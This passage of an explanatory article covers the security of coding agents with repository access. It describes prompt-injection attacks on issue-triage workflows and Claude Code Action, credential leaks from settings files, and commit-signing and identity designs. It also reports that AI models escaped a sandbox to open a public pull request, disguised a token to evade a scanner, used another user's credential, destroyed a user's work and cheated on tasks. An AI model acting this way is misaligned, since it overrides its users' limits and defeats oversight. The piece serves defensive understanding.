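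It isn't certain that the thief got the token by planting text in an issue. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the issue-sorting workflow. Khan calls that workflow the most obvious route, but he tested it only on his own copy of the repository. The unauthorised release was a real attack, and the takeover of Claude is a demonstrated weakness that probably caused it.

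In Khan's tests Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, followed the planted text every time. Newer models may resist more often. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a real attack in late February, when an automated attacker tried to mislead a Claude-based code reviewer through a configuration file. Claude recognised the attempt and refused. Such refusals lower the risk, but an attacker can rephrase and try again, so maintainers shouldn't set an agent's permissions on the assumption that it will refuse.

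Cline fixed several of the weaknesses that made the attack possible. The company removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell access. It stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through GitHub workflows that prove their identity for each release, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal. When staff replace a credential, they must check that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a management page. Khan also recommended a separate package for nightly builds, which would have prevented an attacker with a stolen nightly credential from publishing to regular users.

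Cline admitted to Khan that its response time was "unacceptable". Rizwan concludes that letting a model run shell commands while it processes strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### The "[bot]" exception in Anthropic's action

By default, Claude Code Action responds only to people with write access to the repository. Cline's maintainers had switched off this safeguard, which also had a flaw. GitHub gives apps account names that end in "[bot]", and RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's code accepted any such name without checking the account's permissions.

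Anyone can register a GitHub app, and an app can open an issue on a public repository even if nobody has installed it there. The exception therefore covers apps that the repository's administrators never approved. The action also checked for human users, but only in one of its two modes. In the other mode, a stranger's app could start a run and supply the text Claude would read.

This exposed more than Cline's workflow had, because the action can write code and workflow files by default. RyotaK showed that planted text could lead Claude to disclose credentials, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the repository. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action there, and the change would have spread to the projects that use it.

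RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by refusing apps by default, and kept strengthening the action over the following months, up to version 1.0.94. RyotaK published the details on 1 June. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 on a ten-point severity scale and paid $4,800 in rewards. RyotaK described a demonstration but no actual attack that used the "[bot]" exception.

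Attackers did exploit a related weakness, a setting that lets any GitHub user start the action, which Cline had used. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky, but its own example workflow for sorting issues included it, and many projects copied the example. The documentation advised pairing the setting with very limited permissions, such as permission to edit issues. RyotaK argues that even this is too generous, because someone who gained that permission could change a maintainer's issue before a more powerful agent read it, and the agent would take the new text as the maintainer's. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. It also closed several routes through which secrets could leave a run.

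The code RyotaK quotes shows that the action can also take an SSH signing key. If a project supplies one, a stranger who controls a run could presumably produce commits with valid signatures.

Many projects that use the action refer to it by a general label such as "v1" and automatically get whatever code the label currently points to. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), the advisory for a different flaw in the action, these projects received the fix for that flaw without doing anything. They would have received an attacker's version the same way. Referring to one exact version avoids this, but then somebody has to install each security fix.

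Researchers keep finding similar problems. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* showed that in version 1.0.185, text added after a maintainer's approval could still reach a run with write access. GitHub Security Lab found that an issue-sorting workflow in another project could have exposed its secrets. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that in 2026 researchers demonstrated credential theft and other attacks against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have issued fixes.

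### A bot that opened pull requests for anyone

In June 2026 Microsoft described an attempt its researchers had observed in public. The target was a fork (a separate copy) of a large open-source documentation project. A bot there answered every new issue, and for anyone who asked, it could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request with changes.

Someone opened an issue that looked like an ordinary feature request. The bot followed its instructions and added hidden malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automated rule had merged the change, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the issue's author was using the fork to test which attacks worked. It reports no harm to visitors. It doesn't name the project or the bot's maker, or include a response from either.

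Anyone can propose a change to a public repository from their own copy, but using the bot put its name on the stranger's proposal. A maintainer may read a change from the project's own bot less carefully than one from an unknown account, and automated merging rules or AI reviewers may also give weight to the author's name. Reading the original issue wouldn't always reveal the instructions, because Microsoft also found issues where they were hidden on the web page but included in the text a model would receive.

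In a separate laboratory test of Claude Code Action, Microsoft's team found that Anthropic had hidden secrets from the shell commands Claude ran but not from its file-reading tool, so planted text could lead Claude to disclose an access key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May. Microsoft doesn't mention any attack that used it.

### Setting permissions by who can write to the agent

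David C passes on a rule from a public discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads issues from the public could then read public code and post a comment, but it couldn't use a maintainer's key. The rule is strict enough to stop the agent from labeling issues, since strangers normally can't do that either. A maintainer might reasonably make an exception for labels, which are easy to correct, and still refuse shell access.

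Microsoft recommends a looser test, the "Agents Rule of Two". An AI workflow may have two of the following capabilities but never all three:

- processing text from untrusted people
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

Cline's issue-sorting agent had all three. It read strangers' issues, could run commands that contacted other servers, and held the key that paid for its use of Claude. The publishing credentials were a further secret, though the workflow didn't hold them directly. Anyone applying the rule has to count what an agent can reach through shared storage and other workflows, as well as the credentials in its own settings.

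Maya's overnight agent fails the test too. It reads bug reports and web pages, her SSH agent gives it access to private repositories, and it can edit and push. It couldn't look up a library's documentation or work on a reported bug if she kept it away from outside text, and it couldn't do its job if she stopped it from changing anything. Taking away the SSH agent limits the coding agent less, because it can still edit files and run tests while she does the signing and pushing.

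In August 2026 Willison endorsed similar advice from security researcher Johann Rehberger to run unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network access, and not expose SSH keys or home directories to them. A confined agent can still follow planted instructions and include a harmful edit in its changes, so Maya has to read the changes before she signs them.

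## What have agents done with repository access when nobody attacked them?

Even if none of the bug reports Maya received contained planted text, her agent could publish work she wanted to keep private, use a credential she never gave it, or commit a file with a password in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their models overstepping in ways like these, and security companies have counted thousands of leaked passwords and keys.

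### The result meant for Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of an internal model built to work for long periods on its own. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those. It got past the sandbox that should have blocked outside access and opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

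The contest's instructions were honest and reasonable for an ordinary entrant, so a filter for malicious text would have let them through. The model still followed the wrong text because of the weakness David C describes. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and trained them to do better, but it doesn't say whether forgetting explains pull request 287.

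Earlier models had met the same restrictions and given up on the pull request, but this one kept trying for an hour. A developer who had watched the earlier models stop would have had some reason to think the sandbox was secure, even though none of them had tried hard to get past it.

OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record submissions, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude read the pull request and built on its idea.

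Only a training technique got out, and the contest probably benefited from it. But if Maya's agent published a security fix before she had released it to her users, closing the pull request would help her just as little.

The model must also have had a login or token to open the pull request, and OpenAI doesn't say whose it was. Without a GitHub credential, getting past the sandbox would not have been enough. But an agent can reach credentials its user didn't give it.

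### Credentials that belonged to someone else

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February, describes an incident that occurred while the company's staff were trying out unfinished versions of the model. A user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub personal access token "which it was aware belonged to a different user", and used it.

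The user hadn't given the model a GitHub credential, which is the careful choice according to most advice about agents, but the model found one that a colleague had left accessible. GitHub treats whoever holds a personal access token as its owner, so the pull request would presumably have appeared under the colleague's name. An investigator would then have started by questioning someone who wasn't involved.

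Another of Anthropic's cases is less clear-cut. The model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on its computer and used it to query a bot in a public channel from the user's account. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, which arguably covered the token, but Anthropic still lists the case under acting "irresponsibly". A model with broad permissions has to guess which of the things it can reach its user would want it to use.

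An agent can also do damage without a credential. The same staff saw the model take drastic action in a Git repository and destroy a user's existing changes. Work that Maya hasn't committed may exist only on her laptop. Without access to the SSH agent, her coding agent couldn't push, but it could still overwrite that work.

OpenAI's long-running model also treated a security control as an obstacle. While working on a problem OpenAI had set, it noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to fetch them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it had detected an authentication token, so the model disguised the token. It explained in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, but nobody was reading the session log at the time.

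After incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can stop a session. To test the monitor, the company replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor and the other new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

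In one of the misses, the model found that an expected computing resource was missing. It then connected by SSH to other machines running under its owner's account, and tried to connect to machines belonging to other OpenAI employees, "without a good reason to do so". OpenAI doesn't explain why the latter attempts failed, but the most likely reason is that the owner's credentials didn't work on colleagues' machines. If so, the credential's scope limited the model's access, since neither the model's own judgement nor the monitor had stopped it.

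On a laptop, that scope is often wide. An agent exploring with Maya's personal SSH key could read and change her employer's code as easily as her own library. A deploy key would confine it to one repository.

### How "don't ask again" stored passwords

The largest body of evidence concerns a more ordinary mistake. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. The user can allow the command once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and people who tire of the interruptions have good reason to choose the second. If they do, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder so that it can run matching commands without asking.

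When a user lets Claude Code run a command again without asking, the rule it saves can be a pattern, such as any command that begins with "npm test", or one exact command. If it is an exact command, Claude Code also saves any password or token in it to disk in plain text, and nothing in the user's choice suggests that this will happen. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an invented example in which a rule for running tests appears next to a rule for a single web request that includes a GitLab token.

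The file should stay on the developer's computer. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the first time Claude Code writes the file in a Git repository, it adds the file's name to the user's personal list of files for Git to ignore, which applies only to that user on that computer. This doesn't help if someone has already committed the file, if a folder becomes a repository only later, or if the developer copies the project to another machine. Claude Code doesn't add the name to the project's own ignore list, which would travel with the code.

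In early November 2026, Apiiro, a company that sells application security products, searched public GitHub repositories for the file. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. Of those copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, and together they contained 1,379 different secrets.

The same study also reports a larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, this total includes secrets from older versions of the settings file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved conversations with agents. Only some of the 2,539 secrets therefore come from current copies of the "don't ask again" file.

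More than a third of the 1,379 secrets give direct access to a database. Another 43 are SSH logins for public servers, some with full (root) access, and 42 are tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm. Anyone who finds a working token may be able to push code or publish a package, depending on its permissions, without tricking an agent first. An agent looking for a way to log in, as Opus 4.6 did, could find one in the same place.

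Deleting the file doesn't end the exposure. The Hacker News reports that older versions of the file held another 734 secrets that no longer appear in any current copy, and that 211 forks carried the same secrets as their source repositories. In half of the repositories with a current leak, the secret had been public for at least 217 days. Apiiro advises developers to replace every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up.

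### What Claude's name on the commit shows

Apiiro traced the history of the file in 1,105 of the affected repositories. In 539 of them, just under half, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file. Apiiro takes this to mean that Claude often commits the file itself.

That is a reasonable guess, but the label doesn't show who decided to include the file. A developer may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder, or may have chosen the files personally and let Claude write the message. A commit may also have changed the file without adding the password. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes the finding as commits by Claude that exposed real secrets, which goes beyond what The Hacker News reports. Claude may still have been involved in the other 566 repositories, where the label is missing, because users can turn off the co-author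 line.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, gave a different account in an online discussion quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). He reasoned that people must have created these files by hand and checked them in, because Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian, another security company, disputes this. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 appearances of leaked secrets and found every one in a rule formatted exactly as the permission prompt writes it.

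GitGuardian's evidence makes it hard to believe that people typed these rules themselves. It gives little indication of who committed the file, and the gaps in the ignore list could explain many of the leaks, no matter who committed it. The program still wrote a secret to a place where its user wouldn't think to look, and nobody caught it before the push.

A user had already reported the problem on 11 August 2025, but a bot closed the report in January after 60 days without activity. According to Slashdot, users filed three more reports and got no reply from Anthropic to any of them. Cherny has now said that the company will try basic secret scanning. He also recommends auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation describes this mode as the default in the terminal and in VS Code. But auto mode still asks the user about some commands,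 and Cherny agreed with a reader that the same leak could happen then.

People also make this mistake without an agent's help. In *The New .env*, Radware, also a security company, looked at a different set of files, the ones in which developers write standing instructions for their agents. A person had typed in the key in more than eight out of ten of the exposures found there. So withholding commit rights from agents would prevent only some of these leaks. The developer would have a chance to see the settings file in the list of changes before pushing, but might still miss it when in a hurry.

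A check on the server doesn't rely on anyone noticing the file. GitLab describes a rule, available on its paid plans, that rejects any push adding a file with this name, whether a person or an agent sends it. The rule ignores changes to a copy already in the repository, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

Scanning for secrets is less dependable because many of these passwords are ordinary words in ordinary commands, and scanners mostly look for the distinctive formats of known keys. Of the 1,122 files, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215.

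### How far to trust the counts

Apiiro profits when companies worry about leaked credentials, so it benefits from finding that free scanners miss many of them. It also didn't test whether the credentials worked. It counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token beside the address of a public server. In both cases, an AI reviewer had to agree. Some of the 2,539 may therefore have expired or never been real, although one organisation that Apiiro warned confirmed that its key had been live.

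Two other companies found the same kind of leak using different methods. GitGuardian counted everything that people had uploaded to GitHub since January 2025, including what they later removed. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, searched packages on npm. Both companies also sell security products, but three separate searches are better evidence of a real problem than one.

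| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, current settings files | 104,185 public copies on GitHub, November 2026 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Apiiro, all file types | Also older versions, shared settings and saved conversations | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |
| GitGuardian | Uploads to GitHub, January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 credentials in 23,276 projects |
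| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages, reported April 2026 | Credentials in 33 of 428 settings files |

GitGuardian did check whether its 31,088 credentials worked, and 5,343 of them, about 17%, did when it detected them. Thousands of usable credentials were therefore public at some point. The 17% may not hold for Apiiro's total, because the two companies counted different things at different times.

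### Why there is no failure rate

None of these cases includes the number of failures per thousand tasks, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to give an agent access.

Apiiro's 1.1% comes closest to looking like one, but it is the share of public settings files that contained a secret. It excludes private repositories and projects whose settings file stayed on the laptop. If developers had used Claude Code in a million projects, the 1,122 files with secrets would amount to about one project in 900. With ten million projects, it would be about one in 9,000. Neither figure would measure leaks per task.

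The companies that build the models are better placed to measure this, since they can watch their own staff at work. During internal testing, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, review roughly 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code. The review found "occasional incidents" of the kinds described above, including some in which Opus 4.6 used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. The system card doesn't give the number of incidents or tasks. OpenAI's replay can't show how often such incidents happen either, since the company chose those tasks because the model had misbehaved in them.

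Newer models have improved in some ways and got worse in others. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, with Opus 4.5 as the grader. Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about destructive Git commands, such as overwriting a teammate's work on the server, and it more often warned users who were about to lose data. But when it operated a computer through windows and menus, it was more inclined to work around a blocked task without permission, for instance by creating a missing repository. At OpenAI, the newer model caused trouble that earlier ones hadn't, because it didn't give up. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

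Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and its successors may behave better or worse with other people's tokens. A better model wouldn't by itself stop the settings-file leaks, because the fault, as iTnews notes, lies in Claude Code and not in the model. Apiiro reproduced it with two later models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. But GitGuardian's monthly count of leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. Infobae reports that GitGuardian doesn't know what changed and considers that a question for Anthropic. A shift from permission prompts to auto mode could have caused the drop, but so could other changes to Claude Code.

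Clear instructions help to some extent. In one test, Anthropic gave models impossible coding tasks and counted how often they cheated instead of giving up. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases. When the instructions told it not to cheat and to report an unreasonable task instead, it cheated in 23%. Maya could tell her agent to stop and ask whenever it lacks a credential. She would probably see fewer surprises, but given those results, she still shouldn't leave a token where the agent can find it.

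## Can an agent sign with a key and account of its own?

Maya can give the agent its own signing key or its own account, or she can use a hosted agent whose maker signs its commits. She then wouldn't have to lend the agent her key or make every commit herself, and people reading the project's history could tell the agent's commits from hers. How reliably they could do so depends on who owns the account behind the key and which programs can access the key.

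### A signing key for the agent alone

In *Sandboxing coding agents*, the developer Micah Lee describes a set-up he was using in August 2026. He thinks everyone should be open about their use of AI, so he wants a model's commits to have an author name that is clearly not a person's and to be signed with a key that only agents use.

Lee created a new SSH key pair and registered the public key on his GitHub account for signing only, so the coding agent can't use it to log in as him. He then started a second SSH agent, loaded only the new key into it, and connected it to the coding agent's sandbox. His own key is on a separate hardware device and never enters the sandbox.

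Inside the sandbox, Lee set Git to sign every commit and tag and to use the name "Micah Lee (agent)". The agent pushes code and opens pull requests with a fine-grained token limited to one repository. The sandbox software's instructions suggest storing one GitHub credential for all sandboxes, but Lee advises against it because that would give every agent access to the whole account.

To test the set-up, he asked Claude to add a line to a project's introduction and open a pull request. Claude finished in 30 seconds without asking for any permissions. GitHub marked the commit Verified, and clicking the badge showed that the agent's key had signed it. If Maya had used this set-up, she could have found out within a minute which key signed the 02:14 commit.

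This setup is weak because the key, the token and the email address all belong to Lee's own account, so GitHub treats the agent's signature as his. The word "(agent)" is ordinary text in a settings file inside the sandbox, where the agent can edit it. If the agent dropped the word, by mistake or because it followed planted instructions, the commit would still be Verified under Lee's account, and only the details of the key would show that the agent had signed it. Even when the word is there, Lee finds that it isn't easy to see on GitHub's website.

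A GitHub rule that requires signed commits would accept either Maya's key or the agent's, because both belong to her account. Git on a colleague's machine can be stricter, and the agent's commits will fail verification there if the project's list of allowed signers includes Maya's key but not the agent's.

### A bot account with access to one repository

In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt gives the agent its own GitHub account. The developer creates the account, registers a new SSH key on it, and adds it as a collaborator to selected repositories. If Maya gave a bot account write access only to her login library, the bot's key, unlike hers, could change only that repository.

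The host can then apply different access rules to the bot than to Maya. Poehnelt suggests requiring different reviews for the bot's pull requests and human approval for its changes to critical files. An investigator can also list everything committed under the bot's name.

Poehnelt's way of switching between the two identities is less secure. The agent has to add the bot's name and key to each commit or push command, and its only instruction to do so is in a file of project rules. Any command without the name and key uses the developer's normal settings, so an agent that lost track of the rules during a long session would commit and push as Maya. Poehnelt's commands also don't change Git's signing settings, so on a laptop that signs automatically, the bot's commits would still get Maya's signature.

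The bot's key has no passphrase, so any program that can read the file can use it. Poehnelt acknowledges that the "proper" approach is a sandbox without the developer's credentials, but suggests that it takes too much time.

The two set-ups work better together. Maya could run the agent in a sandbox like Lee's, give it only the bot account's credentials, and register its signing key on the bot account. Someone who stole that key could not use it to get a Verified badge in her name, but she would have a second account to secure.

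### When the platform signs

A developer who uses a hosted agent may not need to manage a signing key. Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, has signed its commits since 3 April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the Verified badge gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The announcement doesn't identify the signing key. GitHub runs the agent and checks the signature, so anyone relying on the badge is trusting GitHub's record of what its own systems did.

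Before that, Copilot's name on a commit was poor evidence that Copilot had made it. In June 2025 a developer writing on the blog Safnet (2025) copied Copilot's author details onto a commit made by hand. The commit looked like Copilot's work, and its missing badge didn't distinguish it because Copilot's real commits had no badge either. Repositories that required signatures had to exclude Copilot or exempt it, an option introduced in GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025).

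Copilot's commits also name whoever gave it the task, listing Copilot as the author and that person as the co-author. Since March 2026 each commit message has included a link to the session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. Maya's investigator had no such link. Copilot's signature covers the whole commit message, including the link, but not the log, which GitHub stores separately.

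GitHub also limits Copilot to the repository it is working in, where it can push to only one branch and never directly to the default branch. However, users can set it to run automatically, either on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue. Commits from these runs get the same badge as commits that a developer is waiting to read.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and coding agents, signs its cloud agents' commits too. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says the private key is held in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. GitHub and GitLab show a Verified badge on the commits, which Cursor says lets a team confirm that a commit "came from Cursor". Robinson, who announced the feature on Cursor's forum, says signing applies to all new runs and needs no set-up.

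The hardware protects the key from theft, but planted text can still lead a cloud agent to make a harmful change. The badge on that change would be accurate, because the change did come from Cursor. Cursor's *Security overview* lists prompt injection among the risks, since cloud agents run commands without asking for approval. Cursor's safeguards against it include limits on network access and draft pull requests for a person to review.

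The badge is also better evidence of which company is behind a commit than of which person is. Cursor's cloud agents always commit as "Cursor Agent" and add the user as co-author, according to a staff reply in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a thread on the company's forum. The user who started the thread wanted to turn this off and couldn't.

But the co-author line is ordinary text and can be wrong. In another thread, *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, Cursor's staff describe a known bug in which the model copies someone else's co-author line from the project's history. Cursor's software then finds a co-author already there and doesn't add the right one. A commit with the wrong co-author would still have a valid signature.

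Companies can also run Cursor's agents on their own machines. The agent then pushes with whatever Git credentials are on the machine and takes its author name from the settings there, according to the same reply. The company has to decide whose account to use, just as Maya does.

### The two signing options in Anthropic's action

Claude Code Action, the package behind Cline's issue-sorting workflow, leaves commits unsigned by default. *Security*, Anthropic's documentation for the action, describes two ways to sign them.

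| | Signing through GitHub's interface | Signing with an SSH key |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the private key | GitHub | The project, as a repository secret |
| Whose commit it appears to be | The app's | The account that owns the key |
| Git operations | Simple commits only | Rebasing, cherry-picking and other standard operations |
| Set-up | One setting | A key pair, a secret and the account's details |

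With the first option, the action sends the changed files to GitHub, which creates the commit and signs it as coming from the app. GitHub also signs commits from *ghcommit*, a separate tool that uses its API, with the key it uses for commits made on its website. GitHub verifies an app's commits this way only if the request contains no custom author or committer. The agent therefore can't name Maya as the author and keep the badge, which makes the author line more trustworthy than one taken from Git's settings.

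However, GitHub signs only the commits it creates itself. Rebasing replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and cherry-picking copies a commit from another branch. Git normally does both on the machine where the agent is working, which doesn't have GitHub's key. The interface also bypasses pre-commit hooks, the checks that many projects have Git run before each commit.

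Anthropic originally signed through the interface by default but stopped in July 2025. According to the release note, reproduced in DevOps Actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025), Claude would switch to normal Git commands, which should make such hooks easier to work with.

With the second option, Claude can sign commits while using ordinary Git commands. In Anthropic's instructions, the developer creates a key without a passphrase, registers the public key on "your GitHub account", and stores the private key as a repository secret. If the developer takes this literally and uses their own account, GitHub will mark Claude's commits as Verified under the developer's name, and the signature will again not show which of them made the commit. Registering the key on a bot account avoids this.

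The project also has to protect a long-lived secret. The documentation for *ghcommit* warns that developers with access to a build system can copy signing keys kept there, so the project has to replace the keys as people leave. The change history of Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* shows that it writes the private key to a file that only the current user can read. Commands that Claude runs normally have that user's permissions, so a stranger who took control of a run could presumably copy the key and keep signing elsewhere until someone removed it from the account. With the first option, the stranger could misuse the app's access during the run but would have no signing key to copy.

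The first option is better for most projects, but a project that needs rebasing can use the second with a bot account's key. Teams that switch from the second option to the first should delete the SSH key setting, because the action uses the SSH key if both options are configured.

Signing as the app doesn't limit what the app may do. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains that the official app serves several products and requests some permissions that the action doesn't use. GitHub doesn't let an administrator accept only some of the requested permissions. An organisation that wants to grant fewer can create its own app with access to code, issues and pull requests.

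### Requiring permission from both the agent and the person

A separate account can let people see information they don't have access to themselves. Suppose Maya's employer gives its agent an account that can read every project, including a confidential one. A new colleague without access to that project could ask the agent to summarise it. The agent would again be a confused deputy, this time for someone inside the company.

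GitLab's answer is composite identity, which GitLab (2025) introduced in January 2025. The agent has a service account, an account for software that no person can log in to. When someone starts the agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but also contains that person's user number. GitLab then checks both identities on every request:

$$\text{allowed}(r) = \text{allowed}_{\text{person}}(r) \wedge \text{allowed}_{\text{service account}}(r)$$

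Here $r$ is a request, such as reading a file or pushing a commit, and $\wedge$ means "and". The colleague's request would fail because the colleague can't read the confidential project. If Maya has the Maintainer role and the service account has the lower Developer role, the agent can do only what a Developer can, according to GitLab's *Composite identity*.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a similar design in *Overlaying Governance*, with a more theoretical argument. They argue that an agent should have its own identity instead of impersonating a user, and should act only with authority a user has delegated to it. They would have the system check both before each action.

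The commits record both parties as well. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its own developers, names the service account as the author and the person as the committer of commits that the agent pushes with Git. This fits the usual meaning of those fields, since the agent wrote the change and the person caused it to enter the repository. The merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request, lists the person as its author. GitLab reasons that prompting an AI system to write code is the same as writing it yourself, so the person shouldn't be able to approve the result as if someone else had written it.

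GitLab's website hasn't always matched these records. *Duo Agent Platform*, a report in GitLab's issue tracker, includes screenshots from 2025 in which an activity feed shows the person as a commit's author, although the commit itself contained the agent's name. GitLab may also replace the committer with its own identity when it signs a commit made through its website or API.

Composite identity can still allow more than a task needs. If Maya and the service account both have access to five projects, an agent she starts in one can reach the other four. The check also uses the permissions of the person who started the agent, not those of whoever wrote the text it reads. If Maya asks the agent to fix a reported bug and the report contains planted instructions, GitLab will check the resulting requests against her permissions and allow them. The rule David C passes on would stop many of those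 requests, because the agent's privileges would drop to those of the bug report's author.

Scheduled automations are an exception to the two-party check. They run under a dedicated service account, and only that account's role limits what they can do. The account is both author and committer because no person started the run. An overnight agent like Maya's would also be an exception if it ran on a schedule.

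### What the agent's signature proves

If Maya's AI agent had worked in a sandbox, with its own signing key and no access to her SSH agent, the investigator would have learned more from the signature.

| What happened | Which key signed |
|---|---|
| Maya wrote the change by hand | Maya's |
| The agent made it at her request | The agent's |
| The agent followed text planted in a bug report | The agent's |
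| Malicious software on the laptop made it | Whichever key the software could reach |
| A thief used a copied key elsewhere | The copied key |

When Maya and the agent both used her key, all five cases looked the same. With separate keys, a signature from the agent's key makes it unlikely that Maya wrote the change by hand, and a signature from hers rules out the agent, but only as long as the sandbox keeps the coding agent away from her SSH agent. The second result may be more valuable, because it restores some of what people used to infer from her signature.

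The coding agent's signature doesn't show whether Maya asked for a change or a stranger planted it, or whether anyone read the code. Lee's key has a passphrase, but he types it when he starts the isolated SSH agent, not for each commit. After that, the coding agent can keep signing commits without him. Any other program in the sandbox that can connect to the SSH agent can also sign, such as a malicious library that the coding agent installs while running the project's tests.

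Maya could use the agent's key too, because it is on her laptop and she knows the passphrase. She could plant a flaw, sign it as the agent, and blame it. The signature would be of little help to a colleague who suspected her. Platform signing makes this harder because she never has the private key. She could still tell a hosted agent exactly which lines to write, but the session log would probably contain her request.

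The separate key is still useful after something goes wrong, because Maya could revoke it without interrupting her own work and search for every commit it had signed. Those commits would keep their Verified badges, so she would have to review each one herself.

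## How can an agent push code without holding a long-lived credential?

An agent can push code with a token that expires within an hour, or it can hold no GitHub credential and send its pushes through a program that adds one. A bot account makes an agent's access easier to recognise and revoke, but the agent usually still holds a key or token that works for months.

### How many credentials never expire

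In November 2026 BlueFlag Security, which sells tools for controlling access to code, published figures on the organisations it had measured. According to Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, 84% of the tokens also allowed code changes, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. Of the developer and service accounts that agents used, 68% had administrator rights. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository.

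BlueFlag benefits from these numbers because it followed the study with new features for governing agents, according to Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* (2026). The study pooled the tokens from all the organisations, so a few large, careless ones could account for much of the 99%. The coverage doesn't give the number of organisations.

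A count of the tokens that exist at one time also over-represents long-lived ones. An organisation that issues 1,000 one-hour tokens a day has only about 42 in force at any moment, while a token without an expiry date stays in the count until someone deletes it. If BlueFlag counted the tokens that existed on a given day, the 99% doesn't show how much of the agents' work relied on permanent ones.

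In September 2026, Hush Security, another security company, studied about 82,000 configuration files from public GitHub repositories. These files can define how a coding agent connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that 12% of the places for a credential contained what appeared to be the credential itself, instead of a reference to one stored elsewhere. Among the credentials whose expiry policy Hush could determine, 80% didn't expire by default. Among those whose reach it could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.

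Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's search covers only default branches, leaves out forks and limits the results of each query. The number of exposed credentials is a lower bound, but the 12% isn't, since the missing files could contain proportionally more or fewer. Hush didn't test whether the credentials worked, and many are for databases and other services, not Git.

Leaked credentials often keep working long after the leak. GitGuardian retested an older set of leaked secrets in January 2026 and found that more than 64% were still valid. Datadog Security Labs tracked a campaign between late December 2025 and early January 2026 in which someone repeatedly used the same stolen tokens from dozens of legitimate GitHub accounts to probe one organisation's private repositories. The attempts failed, but the attacker couldn't have kept reusing the tokens if they had expired after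 an hour.

The time a thief has can be written as

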